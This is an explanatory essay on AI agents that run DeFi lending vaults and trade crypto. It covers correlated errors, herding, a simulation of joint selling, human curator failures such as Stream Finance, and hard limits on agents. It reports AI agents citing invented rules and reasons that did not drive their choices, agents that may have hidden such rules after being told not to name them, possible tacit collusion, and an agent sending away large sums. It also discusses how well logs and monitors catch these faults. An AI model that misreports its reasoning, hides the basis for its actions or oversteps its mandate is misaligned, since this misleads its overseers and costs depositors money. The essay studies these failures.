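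The drop from 57 to 3 per cent may overstate the improvement. Part of the fix was to forbid agents to name invented rules, so some may have kept following such rules without mentioning them. A follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports fabrication in 13.3 per cent of live trades at the start of the 21 days and 6.1 per cent at the end. In decisions not to trade, the rate stayed between 41 and 54 per cent. These figures cover purchases as well as sales, so they are not directly comparable with the 3 per cent, but they show that the problem persisted after the fix.

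Fabricated reasons for doing nothing are especially hard to catch, because a decision not to act leaves no transaction on the blockchain. In lending, an agent that invented a reason to stay in a failing market would look the same from outside as one that had found no need to act.

The same company later ran a second group of agents, mostly with play money. One of them opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Misleading inputs can also cause errors that look valid.

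In the invented vault, every transfer to the eighth market goes to an approved destination, in a permitted form, at the best rate on offer. Checking each transfer on its own would not distinguish it from a good one.

### Reasons that did not drive the choice

Supervisors could ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer may be wrong. DX Research Group tested this in a separate study, MEMEbench, which Barton and colleagues summarise. The team rebuilt real trading situations and rotated ticker names among the tokens, using 383 names in 18,560 model calls. Models picked tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. Because the market data stayed the same when the names changed, the preference had to come from the names. The pattern was similar in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models. A supervisor who read only the explanations would have seen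 a sensible analysis of prices and volumes.

Researchers have found the same gap outside trading. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examines decisions on hiring, loans and university admission, looking for traits that change a model's decision but seldom appear in its reasoning. It reports some in the hiring task. In other experiments, researchers plant a hint to the answer in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), tests published in 2025 found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, mentioned using the hint less than 20 per cent of the time, though they were still more faithful than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites the further difficulty that an account can seem faithful yet leave out a key factor.

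Two studies of investment advice suggest that such a factor might be a model's preference for certain assets. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the shares of large companies, and that models with stronger preferences were more resistant to contrary evidence. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a feature inside a model that affected its preference for Bitcoin. Amplifying the feature raised Bitcoin's share of a portfolio by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing it lowered the share by 4.6 points. Because the researchers altered the feature deliberately, the result shows that an internal preference can change how money is allocated, but not how often this happens in normal use.

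Stated reasoning still has some value, however. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and checked separately whether the decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the decision. The action differed from the decision only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of the time. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from the free text, would have put that figure at 22 to 26 per cent for two of the models, because the models mention several options before they choose one. This is a reason for caution about any rate based on labelled traces, including those from DX Terminal Pro.

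The weak point was turning reasoning into a decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent, stated that it needed only 16.7 per cent, and repeated a rule under which it should raise, but then only called. Such lapses made up about a third of the model's errors that Wang could classify, and nearly all were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

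A simple program can catch that kind of error before the agent acts, because the text contains the numbers, the rule and the decision, and they contradict each other. The preference for animal names would pass this check because the explanation is consistent with the choice.

A safety calculation in an agent's text also doesn't prove that the agent used it. Barton and colleagues told agents in the second group to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. Agents stated that distance for 45 per cent of new positions, but made those positions no smaller than the rest. The exchange later forcibly closed 5.8 per cent of those positions, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others.

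### Whether logs help in time

Human judgement is opaque too. MEMEbench gave models the same decision thousands of times, changing only the token's name, and exposed a bias that their explanations had concealed. Nobody can run that test on a human curator. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes the human investor's reasoning as a "black box" and counts written reasoning as an advantage of agents, provided researchers first establish that the text is more than "cheap talk". Sentora, which wants software to run vaults, argues that a curator's reputation is no substitute for guarantees a machine can verify. The Slope2 dispute gives this some support, since at least part of the judgement that outsiders could not inspect was human.

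DX Terminal Pro kept a fuller record of its agents' decisions than most firms could keep of a person's. For every model call, it stored the user's settings, the prompt, the reasoning, the proposed action, the result of the checks, the portfolio and the outcome on the blockchain. Without this record, an investigator would see only a missed trade and couldn't tell whether the cause was an error in the model's reasoning, a contradictory instruction, an out-of-date memory or a correct rejection by the software.

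Agents can arguably be easier to audit than people, but few systems record enough to make this possible. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that had recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They rank an agent's own reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence and records held by others, such as a blockchain, as the strongest. A vault therefore has excellent evidence of what its agent did but poor evidence of why it did it.

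Rerunning an agent's decision helps explain an error less than it would with ordinary software. When Barton and colleagues gave models the same situation three times and required a trade, one model changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and two others in 90 to 95 per cent. One rerun cannot establish why an agent made a particular transfer, although many reruns can reveal a tendency, as they did in MEMEbench.

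Even a complete log may be read too late to prevent a loss. DX Research Group used its labels only for later analysis and never fed them back into live trading. There were about 250 model calls a minute, too many for people to read the traces as they arrived. A single vault produces far fewer traces. The invented agent makes 40 transfers in 40 minutes, and one person could read 40 short explanations. But each would correctly state that the eighth market paid the highest rate and that the oracle showed a normal price. The reader would find the error only by looking up the collateral's market price elsewhere.

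Software can read faster, but the results so far are modest. Barton and colleagues had a small separate model read each order from the second group of agents and flag the riskiest tenth. It caught 71 of the 205 positions that the exchange later closed by force, while a method based on ordinary market and account figures caught 57. About one in nine of the model's flags was right. The model helped only after the agent had written its order, so it could hold back a bad order but not warn of one in advance. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional.

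Logs are more useful once somebody knows there is a problem. Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions almost at once but could not tell where they came from, and a record linking each order to its source would have shortened those 45 minutes. In the Resolv collapse, by contrast, Re7 spent 25 of its 39 minutes waiting for an alert. If the invented vault's 40 minutes were divided similarly, $50 million would be gone before anyone had a reason to open the log. Even the best log could then save only part of the other $30 million. Saving any of the first $50 million would require an earlier alarm, like the price monitor that alerted kpk within minutes without using anyone's reasoning.

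## When errors strike many markets or many agents at once

Yurov's third premise, that an agent works across several markets, covers two dangers. One agent can repeat a mistake in every market it manages, losing money for its own vault's depositors. Many agents at different firms can also make the same mistake because they share a model, a data source or a set of rules. Those losses can reach people who never gave money to an agent but lend and trade in the same markets. A curator can guard against repeated mistakes inside the vault, but can do little about other firms' agents.

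### One agent in eight markets

Suppose the invented vault's agent has a 1 per cent chance each month of a serious error in each of its eight markets, and each error costs $5 million. The average loss is 8 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $0.4 million a month. This average is the same whether each error has its own cause or one fault produces all eight, but a shared fault makes a very large loss more likely.

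| In one month | Each error has its own cause | One fault causes all eight errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Chance of any loss | 7.7 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more | About 1 in 370 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing $40 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 |

If the eight errors have separate causes, the chance that they all happen together is 0.01 to the eighth power, but if they share a cause, one event is enough to produce all eight.

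The vault with the shared fault also looks safer most of the time. It has a 79 per cent chance of going two years without a loss, compared with 15 per cent for the vault whose errors are separate. A depositor comparing the two records would probably choose the vault with the shared fault, even though it can lose $40 million in a day.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small share of errors with a common cause can greatly raise the risk of a very large loss. If only a tenth of the errors in each market come from a common fault, the chance of losing $40 million is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten trillion times higher than with separate causes. The number of markets is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a very large loss unless one also knows what they have in common.

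For an AI agent, the obvious common factors are the model, the prompt and the data. An agent that mistakes a cap for a target will probably do so in all eight markets, because it reads all eight caps the same way. But a forged forum post about one kind of collateral would mislead it only in the markets that use that collateral.

### Thousands of agents in one market

In the memecoin market DX Terminal Pro, the agents shared a model and saw the same prices. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not talk to each other, but Barton and colleagues explain that each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that the other agents saw on their next turn.

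In that hour, 45 per cent of the agents bought the same token, which chance can't explain. The average agent had a turn roughly every five minutes and traded on about one in 25 turns, so it made about one trade every two hours, in any of 12 tokens.

Agents also sold together. Over the 21 days, the researchers counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. In the largest cascade, 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

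A popular token could have ten sales in ten minutes on a busy afternoon without any herding. About 300,000 transactions over 21 days and 12 tokens average roughly eight per token every ten minutes, purchases included, so ten sales is above average. The POOPCOIN wave is much better evidence of herding, since its sales came at more than seven times the average trading rate.

Barton and colleagues also report evidence that agents did not all trade the same way, since 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to users' different settings, strategies and existing holdings, which led one model to make different decisions about the same market. This suggests that agents can behave differently without running on different models. But a window with 60 sales and a single purchase counts as two-sided, and the busiest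 windows, which hold the most trades, are the most likely to contain at least one of each. Most of the 438 POOPCOIN sales could have fallen in two-sided windows and still have pushed the price down.

The researchers write that the waves resemble ordinary speculation, in which people also chase whatever is attracting attention, and that the agents' shared model, prompt structure and market data "likely amplified them". They do not claim to know why the agents herded. Nobody ran the same market with human traders or with a mixture of models, so the size of the amplification is unknown.

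Buying a memecoin makes it look more attractive to the next agent, whereas a deposit in a sound lending market lowers utilisation, and so the interest rate, which sends the next agent elsewhere. This correction fails in a market like the invented vault's eighth, where borrowers take every new deposit immediately, so the rate does not fall and every agent looking for the best rate makes the same mistake.

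Lending agents may also be less protected by variety in their instructions. Most curators want a good yield at low risk, so they probably give their agents more similar instructions than DX Terminal Pro's users do.

### A simulation of joint selling

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI agents that manage many clients' savings, and asks whether they would sell together because they use the same models or because they follow the same risk rules. A simulation can vary one of these causes at a time, which a live market doesn't allow.

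The simulated market has shares in 20 large American companies, plus cash. Its underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real prices between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms a view of every share and shifts its client's portfolio towards the ones it prefers. Part of that view is common to all language models, part is specific to one provider's model, and part reflects the client's situation.

A risk check then runs every day by fixed rules. Half of the agents follow a volatility rule and reduce their holdings when recent price swings exceed a target. Thirty per cent follow a loss rule and halve the client's holdings after a fall of 15 per cent. Agents trade at once, and their orders move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount the market has yet to absorb.

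Kohli took several settings from published measurements. Kohli gave one provider 80.5 per cent of the users, which was its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Earlier research on trading models suggested that 48 per cent of the variation in the models' views is common to all of them. Nobody has measured the agents' share of the stock market, so Kohli tried guesses from 1 to 15 per cent.

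With these settings, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. For a large number of clients, the formula is:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the part of the views that is specific to each client, set at 0.4, and *ρ* is the part of the rest that all models share, 0.48. *H* measures how concentrated the providers are, as the sum of their squared market shares. It is 0.66 for chatbots and would be close to zero if countless small providers split the market. Even then, the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

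#### The multiplier

The risk rules can turn one fall in prices into another. When prices drop, some agents must sell, which lowers prices further and forces more sales. If each round of selling causes a fall *κ* times as large as the one before, the total is:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − *κ*)

If *κ* is 0.5, an initial fall of 2 per cent leads to further falls of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent and so on, and the total approaches 4 per cent. At 0.8 the total is five times the initial fall, and at 0.95 it is 20 times. If *κ* reaches 1, the falls stop shrinking and the formula no longer gives a finite total. *κ* rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of them that follow such rules, how much they sell in response to a given fall, and how strongly their sales move the price.

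This simple version assumes that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In the main simulation, large orders have proportionally less effect, so the cascades die out. Even when Kohli restored the proportional effect, put every agent under the risk rules and raised the agents' share of the market to 20 per cent, the estimate of *κ* reached only 0.06, a multiplier of about 1.06. This suggests that most of the damage comes from agents selling at the same moment, and little from the further selling this sets off.

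Kohli measures joint selling mainly by how far the agents push down the share index in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. That fall was at least 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser with the same views, which reviews its clients once a month on staggered dates. At a 5 per cent share, the agents caused 1.82 times as much joint selling as these advisers, but the margin of error is 0.79 either way, so the true difference could be small.

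The damage also depends on the kind of crisis. Kohli replayed past crashes with agents in charge of 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and started to buy back before the low point, which made the overall fall 1.5 percentage points smaller.

#### What reduces joint selling

Kohli tried several remedies on identical simulated markets, with agents managing 5 per cent of each.

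| Remedy | Change in joint selling | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten model providers | No measurable change | None measurable |
| Double the client-specific part of each view, from 0.4 to 0.8 | Up 6 per cent | Clients' risk-adjusted return rises by 0.4 points a year |
| Add a large amount of random noise to each view | Up 12 per cent | Clients lose about 2.3 points a year |
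| Spread each trade over five days | Down 24 per cent | Clients gain 0.4 points a year |
| Limit the agents' combined trading on days when it is unusually heavy | Down 35 per cent | The limit applies on 15 per cent of days |
| Give agents different risk thresholds | Down 52 per cent | None measurable |
| Combine slower trades, the trading limit and different thresholds | Down 63 per cent | The limit applies on under 1 per cent of days |

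More providers made no difference because an agent's views mostly lead it to sell one share and buy another. The whole index falls when agents cut all their holdings at once, which the risk rules in this model require them to do.

The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent used the volatility rule, different thresholds reduced joint selling by 65 per cent, while slower trades reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent used the loss rule, slower trades reduced joint selling by 34 per cent, and different thresholds had no clear effect.

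The number of providers mattered when only one of them failed. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's model for five days. The index fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of the agents, but by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false news reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 per cent in both cases. Using different models therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, but not from false data that reaches all of them.

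Crowding into or out of single shares is closer to what happens in lending, where an agent mostly moves money from one market to another. Kohli concludes that model diversity and client-specific views both help with this kind of crowding, but the paper's figures support only the claim about client-specific views. Those views reduced relative price movements by 10 to 15 per cent, while ten equal providers reduced them by at most 5 per cent and had no measurable effect in the standard setting.

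The simulated agents also follow equations with random inputs instead of using language models. The simulation can therefore show what happens when agents share views and rules, but not whether real agents would share them. Investors who would buy when the agents sell too cheaply appear only indirectly in the simulation. Kohli acknowledges that these investors could soften the falls, or make them worse by selling first.

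### Why slower exits would not work in lending

Selling slowly helps a client in Kohli's stock market because smaller orders get better prices, but withdrawing slowly from a lending market can cost a vault everything it has there. Suppose ten vaults have each put $10 million into a market where 90 per cent of the money is on loan, so only $10 million is available. If the collateral fails and all ten try to leave, the quickest gets its money back and the other nine get nothing until borrowers repay. A vault that spread its withdrawal over five days would leave the cash to the others.

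Giving vaults different thresholds has the same drawback. It would stop them from leaving at the same moment, but the vault with the least sensitive threshold would be last in the queue. Each curator therefore has a reason to react faster than the rest, as kpk decided to do after the Resolv attack, even though faster reactions don't increase the money available. Curators are therefore unlikely to volunteer for the remedies that work best in the simulation.

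A shared false alarm would do a different kind of harm. A single vault that leaves a healthy market unnecessarily loses little more than some interest. If the ten vaults all tried to leave, they would take the last of the market's cash, so the remaining depositors couldn't withdraw, and in Gauntlet's example the borrowers' rate would immediately rise from 4 to 16 per cent.

### The Bank of England's concern

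A firm can test its own agent, but it can't see how many other firms' agents would react the same way. Financial regulators are better placed to look for such similarities. At the Bank of England, this is the job of the Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

On 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the provision of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's summary in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

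Liquidity in a securities market depends on dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. If their agents herded, all withdrawing on the same signal, investors who needed to sell would find few buyers. Agents might also collude without exchanging a message, if two dealers' agents learned that both earn more when neither offers a better price. From its owner's point of view, neither agent would be making an error, so a guardrail that checks a single account for losses would not detect the collusion.

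The Bank's interest in the subject has grown. Hall discussed AI models as a possible threat to financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at the time, though he named herding as a potential one. By April 2026 the Bank was simulating AI risks with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned in June about agents that react in unison. In November the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

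Unlike most of the firms that write about vault agents, the Bank has no product to sell. But it is warning about what agents could do as their use spreads, which is weaker evidence than a loss that has already happened. Its main concern is also payments, trading and investment services, which are far larger than vault lending. A run of bad decisions by every vault agent would be disastrous for their depositors but would have little effect on the wider financial system, because only about $6 billion is under curation.

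### When spreading money reduces risk

Investors spread their money so that one failure can't ruin them, and an agent with eight markets is safer against some losses than an agent with one. If the invented vault has $12.5 million in each market and one collateral asset collapses, the vault can lose $12.5 million there and keep the rest. This works even though a single agent manages all eight markets, provided that the collateral in the other seven is sound and the agent leaves the money where it is.

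Spreading money across markets does not protect against a mistake that the agent makes in all of them. With one shared fault, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of losing $40 million, the same as if it had risked the $40 million in a single market. Markets that look separate can also fail together if they use the same collateral or oracle, so a curator may want to cap total exposure to each collateral asset and oracle as well as to each market.

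Spreading money across markets also does not help if the agent can move it back into one. In the earlier example, the vault had almost nothing in the affected market when the collateral failed, but one error there still caused an $80 million loss because the agent moved in money from the other seven markets.

A curator could also let the agent move money only when a second agent, using a different model, agrees. If each is wrong once in 100 decisions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But if their errors are as closely correlated as Kohli assumes the models' views to be, both will be wrong about once in 200, which is only half a single agent's error rate. MEMEbench found similar biases in different developers' models, which gives some reason to expect the higher rate.

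Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes a stronger form of separation, in which markets are segmented to preserve a human fallback. The paper's main reason is that people may be unable to understand or predict what AI agents will do, but segmentation could also keep one shared error from reaching every market.

For a vault, a separate source of information probably matters more than a separate model. Two agents that both relied on the eighth market's oracle would probably agree even if they ran different models, while a price monitor like kpk's would show a discrepancy.

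## Whether human curators lose less

In the conclusion, Yurov compares agents with manual operation only on speed. An agent that loses money faster when it is wrong can still lose less over a year if it is wrong rarely enough. A fair comparison needs to include how often agents and people make serious errors and how much each error costs.

### The break-even rule

Multiplying the two figures gives the average loss:

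annual loss = serious errors per year × loss per error

In the hypothetical vault, an agent without guardrails loses $80 million in the 40 minutes before people stop it. A human curator who moves $2 million once a day loses $2 million in the same time. To lose no more than the curator over the long run, the agent can make at most one error for every 40 the curator makes. If the curator makes two such errors a year and loses $4 million, the agent matches that average loss with one error every 20 years.

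The factor of 40 assumes that someone corrects the curator within a day. A curator who keeps sending $2 million a day to a failed market for a week loses $14 million, and the factor drops to just under six. After 40 days the curator has also lost $80 million, so the agent performs no worse than the curator if they err equally often.

Showing that an agent meets the standard would take a very long record. An agent that averages one error every 20 years still has a 5 per cent chance of going 60 years without one, so it would take about 60 error-free years to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's true error rate is lower than that. Sixty vaults could supply that record in one year, but only if their errors had separate causes, and vaults that run the same model probably have some causes of error in common.

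Even at break-even, the agent's depositors carry more risk. One $80 million loss in 20 years costs the same on average as two $2 million losses every year, but it takes most of the vault at once. He and Chitra have this in mind when they call curation "a worst-case problem, not an average-case one".

### The case for machines and the case for people

Sentora and Gauntlet both make money from curation and disagree about who should do it. Sentora is promoting vaults that software runs within a policy set by people. Gauntlet sells curation in which people approve every important decision, although it uses its own agent, Aria, to sort alerts.

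Sentora argues, in effect, that people make more errors as the work grows. A curator has to follow collateral quality, oracle accuracy, cash for withdrawals, concentration among borrowers and several other risks in every market. No team can watch all of this at once, and Sentora thinks hiring more analysts will not solve the problem. People also review risks only periodically, so risk builds up between reviews. Sentora adds that a reputation is not a guarantee, but that point is more about trust than about how often people err.

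Re7 took 39 minutes to act in the Resolv collapse, which supports the point about response. But kpk's fixed rules reacted within minutes that night, so the need for constant attention supports automation in general, and language models only partly. Sentora also cites online advertising and high-frequency trading as fields where people now write the rules and software applies them. But a badly placed advertisement costs little, and automated trading produced Knight's $460 million loss.

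He and Chitra worry mostly about what an error costs. They favour keeping people in charge partly because markets can change suddenly, some credit risk isn't recorded on any blockchain, and there is no room for experiments. When a dollar token trades below a dollar on one exchange, for example, someone has to judge within minutes whether the token or the price feed has failed.

The objection to experiments applies to people too, since a new human curator also learns while managing depositors' money. An agent can at least replay thousands of past situations before it handles any deposits. But replays cannot cover kinds of attack nobody has seen, and He and Chitra point out that historical data often contains nothing about new combinations of markets.

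Gauntlet's own losses complicate its case. Its approval rule covers changes that an agent starts, but the money its vaults lost in the Resolv collapse probably left under a standing permission that let it move without anyone's approval at the time.

Neither firm publishes how often its people or its software make serious errors, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the break-even rule.

### Stream Finance

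In November 2025, human judgement failed on a far larger scale than automation did in the Resolv collapse. Stream Finance took USDC deposits from customers, invested them, and issued a dollar token called xUSD in return. The token paid about 18 per cent a year when Aave paid 4.8 per cent on USDC. Omelchenko writes in *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* that Stream never fully disclosed its strategies.

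Part of its growth was circular. Stream posted xUSD as collateral, borrowed dollars against it, and used them to create more xUSD, partly through a partner called Elixir. Vaults that lent against xUSD were therefore helping to fund the creation of more of the same collateral. In one chain of transactions, $1.9 million of USDC produced about 14.5 million xUSD.

On 4 November, Stream announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million, and it froze withdrawals. Within a day, xUSD fell from $1.26 to as low as $0.16.

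Stream's founders had handed control to a trader that January, and in December they sued him and the outside manager. DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner* sets out their allegations. They say they pressed for more information in September and got excuses. They believe the manager lost a personal position in the market crash of 10 October and covered the loss with Stream's money. The manager allegedly blamed a laptop destroyed in a car accident before admitting the loss on 2 November, 23 days after the market crash. The trader has said he learned of the loss only shortly before the public did.

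DL News puts the loss at about 17 per cent of the assets entrusted to Stream, but circular lending had inflated the asset total. Rekt News' *The Loop Contagion* cites a warning that only $170 million backed $530 million of liabilities. If that was right, the manager lost more than half of the real money.

Lenders were owed far more than the missing $93 million. The Defiant's *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss* reports that Yields and More, a group that tracks DeFi investments, found about $285 million of debt and warned that there might be more. The crypto news site ForkLog breaks the total down: $123.6 million from TelosC, $68 million from Elixir (a disputed figure), $25.4 million from MEV Capital, $19.1 million from Varlamore, $14.2 million from Re7, and smaller sums from others. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* puts MEV Capital's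 assets under management at $915 million, so its share of the debt was under 3 per cent of what it managed.

Much of this lending went through markets on Euler, Silo and Morpho that accepted Stream's tokens as collateral. When xUSD fell 85 per cent, a vault that had lent $85 against $100 of it was left with $15 of collateral, and the remaining $70 of the loan was unsecured. The $285 million is Stream's debt, and the final loss depends on how much liquidators recover.

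The collapse also affected vaults that had avoided Stream. Gauntlet held no xUSD and reported no bad debt. But other curators, short of cash to repay their own depositors, withdrew money from sound markets they shared with Gauntlet. For about six hours, less than 1 per cent of deposits in two groups of Gauntlet's vaults was available for withdrawal, according to *Gauntlet USDC Balanced Vault Recorded 35% Supply Increase During Liquidity Stress Period* (Del Zingaro and Alifierakis, 2025), a company report that presents the episode as a success.

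The Stream losses show that slow decisions can lose very large sums when nobody corrects them for weeks. The size of the losses doesn't prove that people are worse curators than agents, because people chose the collateral for practically every vault in 2025 and so made nearly all the bad choices.

### Noticing and acting

Some people did spot the anomaly. On 28 October, a week before the announcement, Schlag, the pseudonymous head of the vault manager Yearn, published a detailed account of the circular lending. He thought the real backing might be less than ten cents on the dollar. Other analysts had grown suspicious because Stream seemed untouched by the crash of 10 October.

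Several curators stayed in anyway, and Omelchenko writes that lending protocols took xUSD as collateral "despite evidently being aware" of how Stream created it. Yurov's premise holds only if the person in charge of the vault notices the anomaly and acts on it. In Stream's case, the person who raised the alarm worked for a different firm from the people who could have moved the money.

Leaving would have cost little for a curator who could still withdraw. Even at 18 per cent a year, $10 million earns only about $35,000 in interest a week. If failure would wipe out the whole sum, leaving makes sense once the chance of failure that week exceeds about 1 in 290. It is hard to see how a careful reader of Schlag's article could have put the chance lower than that.

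But some lenders may have been unable to withdraw. In the private Morpho vault that Schlag described, Stream was the only borrower, so lenders could get their money back only if Stream repaid. Curators also had a reason to stay. They earn a share of the interest, and *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* observes that many depositors look at the headline yield without fully adjusting for risk, which lets a riskier vault charge more.

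An agent might have handled the public warning better or worse. It could have read Schlag's article within seconds, while a program that watched only prices would have had little to react to until the run began. But the agent could also have read the next day's reply from the trader in charge of Stream, who promised an insurance fund of more than $10 million and said that positions outside the main wallet were "fully liquid immediately". Nobody knows whether it would have believed the article or the reply.

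The manager's hidden loss was a different problem because it didn't appear on any blockchain. Gauntlet reasonably argues that such risks need a human analyst, since a person can demand documents and refuse to lend without them. But Stream's founders say they did ask and were given false answers for weeks.

### Agents against people in live trading

Contests could in principle measure what the two firms leave out. Three recent comparisons include a human group, but all three are about trading rather than lending.

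Aster, a crypto exchange, gave people and AI agents $10,000 each to trade for two weeks and announced the results in a press release, The Daily Hodl's *Aster ‘Human Versus AI’ Live Trading Competition Season One Concludes* (2026). DX Research Group compared its second group of agents with ordinary customers of Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the agents traded at. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes a simulation in which the investment firm Elm Wealth showed language models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and asked them to bet on how markets had moved.

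| Comparison | Agents | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, two weeks, results in January 2026 | 30 agents lost 4.48 per cent overall; none had a position closed by force | 70 people lost 32.22 per cent overall; 43 per cent had positions closed by force | Supplied by Aster |
| DX Research Group, four days to 15 August 2026 | 41 per cent of 353 completed trades made money | 50 per cent of 16,009 completed trades made money | Mostly play money for agents, real for people |
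| Elm Wealth, about 200 sessions, June 2026 | Claude beat the human players in 76 per cent of sessions, ChatGPT in 63, Grok in 51 and Gemini in 43 | The benchmark | Simulated |

Aster's result favours the agents, but its rules encouraged people to gamble. ForkLog reports that the exchange covered all losses and let traders keep their profits. Under those rules, someone who bets the full $10,000 on a coin toss gains $5,000 on average, whereas the same bet would gain nothing on average if they had to cover their own losses. This may explain why so many people were wiped out and why a person came first, with a profit of $13,650. The best agent came eighth. The press release doesn't say whether language models chose the agents' trades.

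Human curators did better than agents by nine percentage points in DX Research Group's figures, but that gap is smaller than the margin of error on the agents' 41 per cent. If every trade were independent, the margin would be about 5 points either way. Trades on the same day depend on the same market, however, and Barton and colleagues warn that margins calculated trade by trade are about 2.5 times too narrow, which makes the actual margin about 13 points.

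Over a week, 15 per cent of the agents made money, compared with 53 per cent of the people. A gap that wide is less likely to be due to chance, but a fall in prices that week could explain much of it, because about 78 per cent of the agents' trades were bets on rising prices, against 60 per cent of the people's. The human sample also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

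Elm Wealth's test is the most relevant to the break-even rule because it separates how often a model is right from how much it bets. Claude and ChatGPT were fairly good at predicting the direction of the market, but their average bets on shares were 7 to 12 times their money. At 12 times, a move of just over 8 per cent in the wrong direction wipes out all of a model's money, and American shares have moved by more than 9 per cent on seven days since 2000. A model can therefore win most sessions and still go bankrupt. The models may also have predicted well partly because the front pages were historical and they could have learned in training what happened next.

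Barton and colleagues found a similar fault in their own agents, whose typical position was five times the money behind it in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. Forced closures rose from 0.7 per cent of positions in the calmest sixth of conditions to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile sixth. Most of the positions were simulated, and the simulator closed them later than Hyperliquid would have. A newer model might not fix the fault, because the team found no clear difference in decision quality when it replayed 416 trading situations with three leading models.

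Rankings change quickly in contests without a human group. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that four of six models lost money and DeepSeek came second in the first season of Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in late 2025. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that a DeepSeek model came last in six weeks of trading, with a loss of 15.1 per cent. In a later round of Alpha Arena, only six of 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Jim Moran, who follows 11 such contests, is quoted in the article and considers most of them too short and noisy for firm conclusions. The article adds that most human fund managers also do worse than the market, so a losing agent is not necessarily worse than a person.

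Luck can decide which agent does better, even when the agents are identical. Barton and colleagues ran agents with the same instructions on schedules that differed by 15 minutes, and in one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other gained $21.

A short contest is also unlikely to include the rare failures, such as Stream and Resolv, that cause a lending curator's worst losses. If a vault faces two such failures a year, a two-week contest has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one. The other 93 per cent of contests would measure who earns more interest in quiet markets, and might well reward the agent that takes the most risk.

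*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published in November 2026 by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that securities traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and human relationships are valuable. The traders have an obvious interest in that forecast. Relationships also matter less in a vault, which lends to strangers by published rules, than on a trading desk, where people negotiate with clients they know. The concern about rogue agents applies just as much to vaults, where no one can contact an anonymous borrower to ask for the money back.

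## Hard limits on size and rate

Hard limits are ceilings that hold whatever the agent decides. With them, a vault can lower the loss per error without knowing how often its agent goes wrong. This is useful because nobody has published the error rates, the other figure that the break-even rule needs. In the bound on the loss, a cap on one market lowers *M*, the money within the agent's reach, and a limit on transfers per minute lowers *r*, the rate at which the agent can misplace money. Both limits work even if nobody understands why the agent acted, which helps when its errors are hard to see.

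### Instructions, alerts and warnings

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a stranger who had asked for about $320. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), the agent's builder had told it to "make no mistakes".

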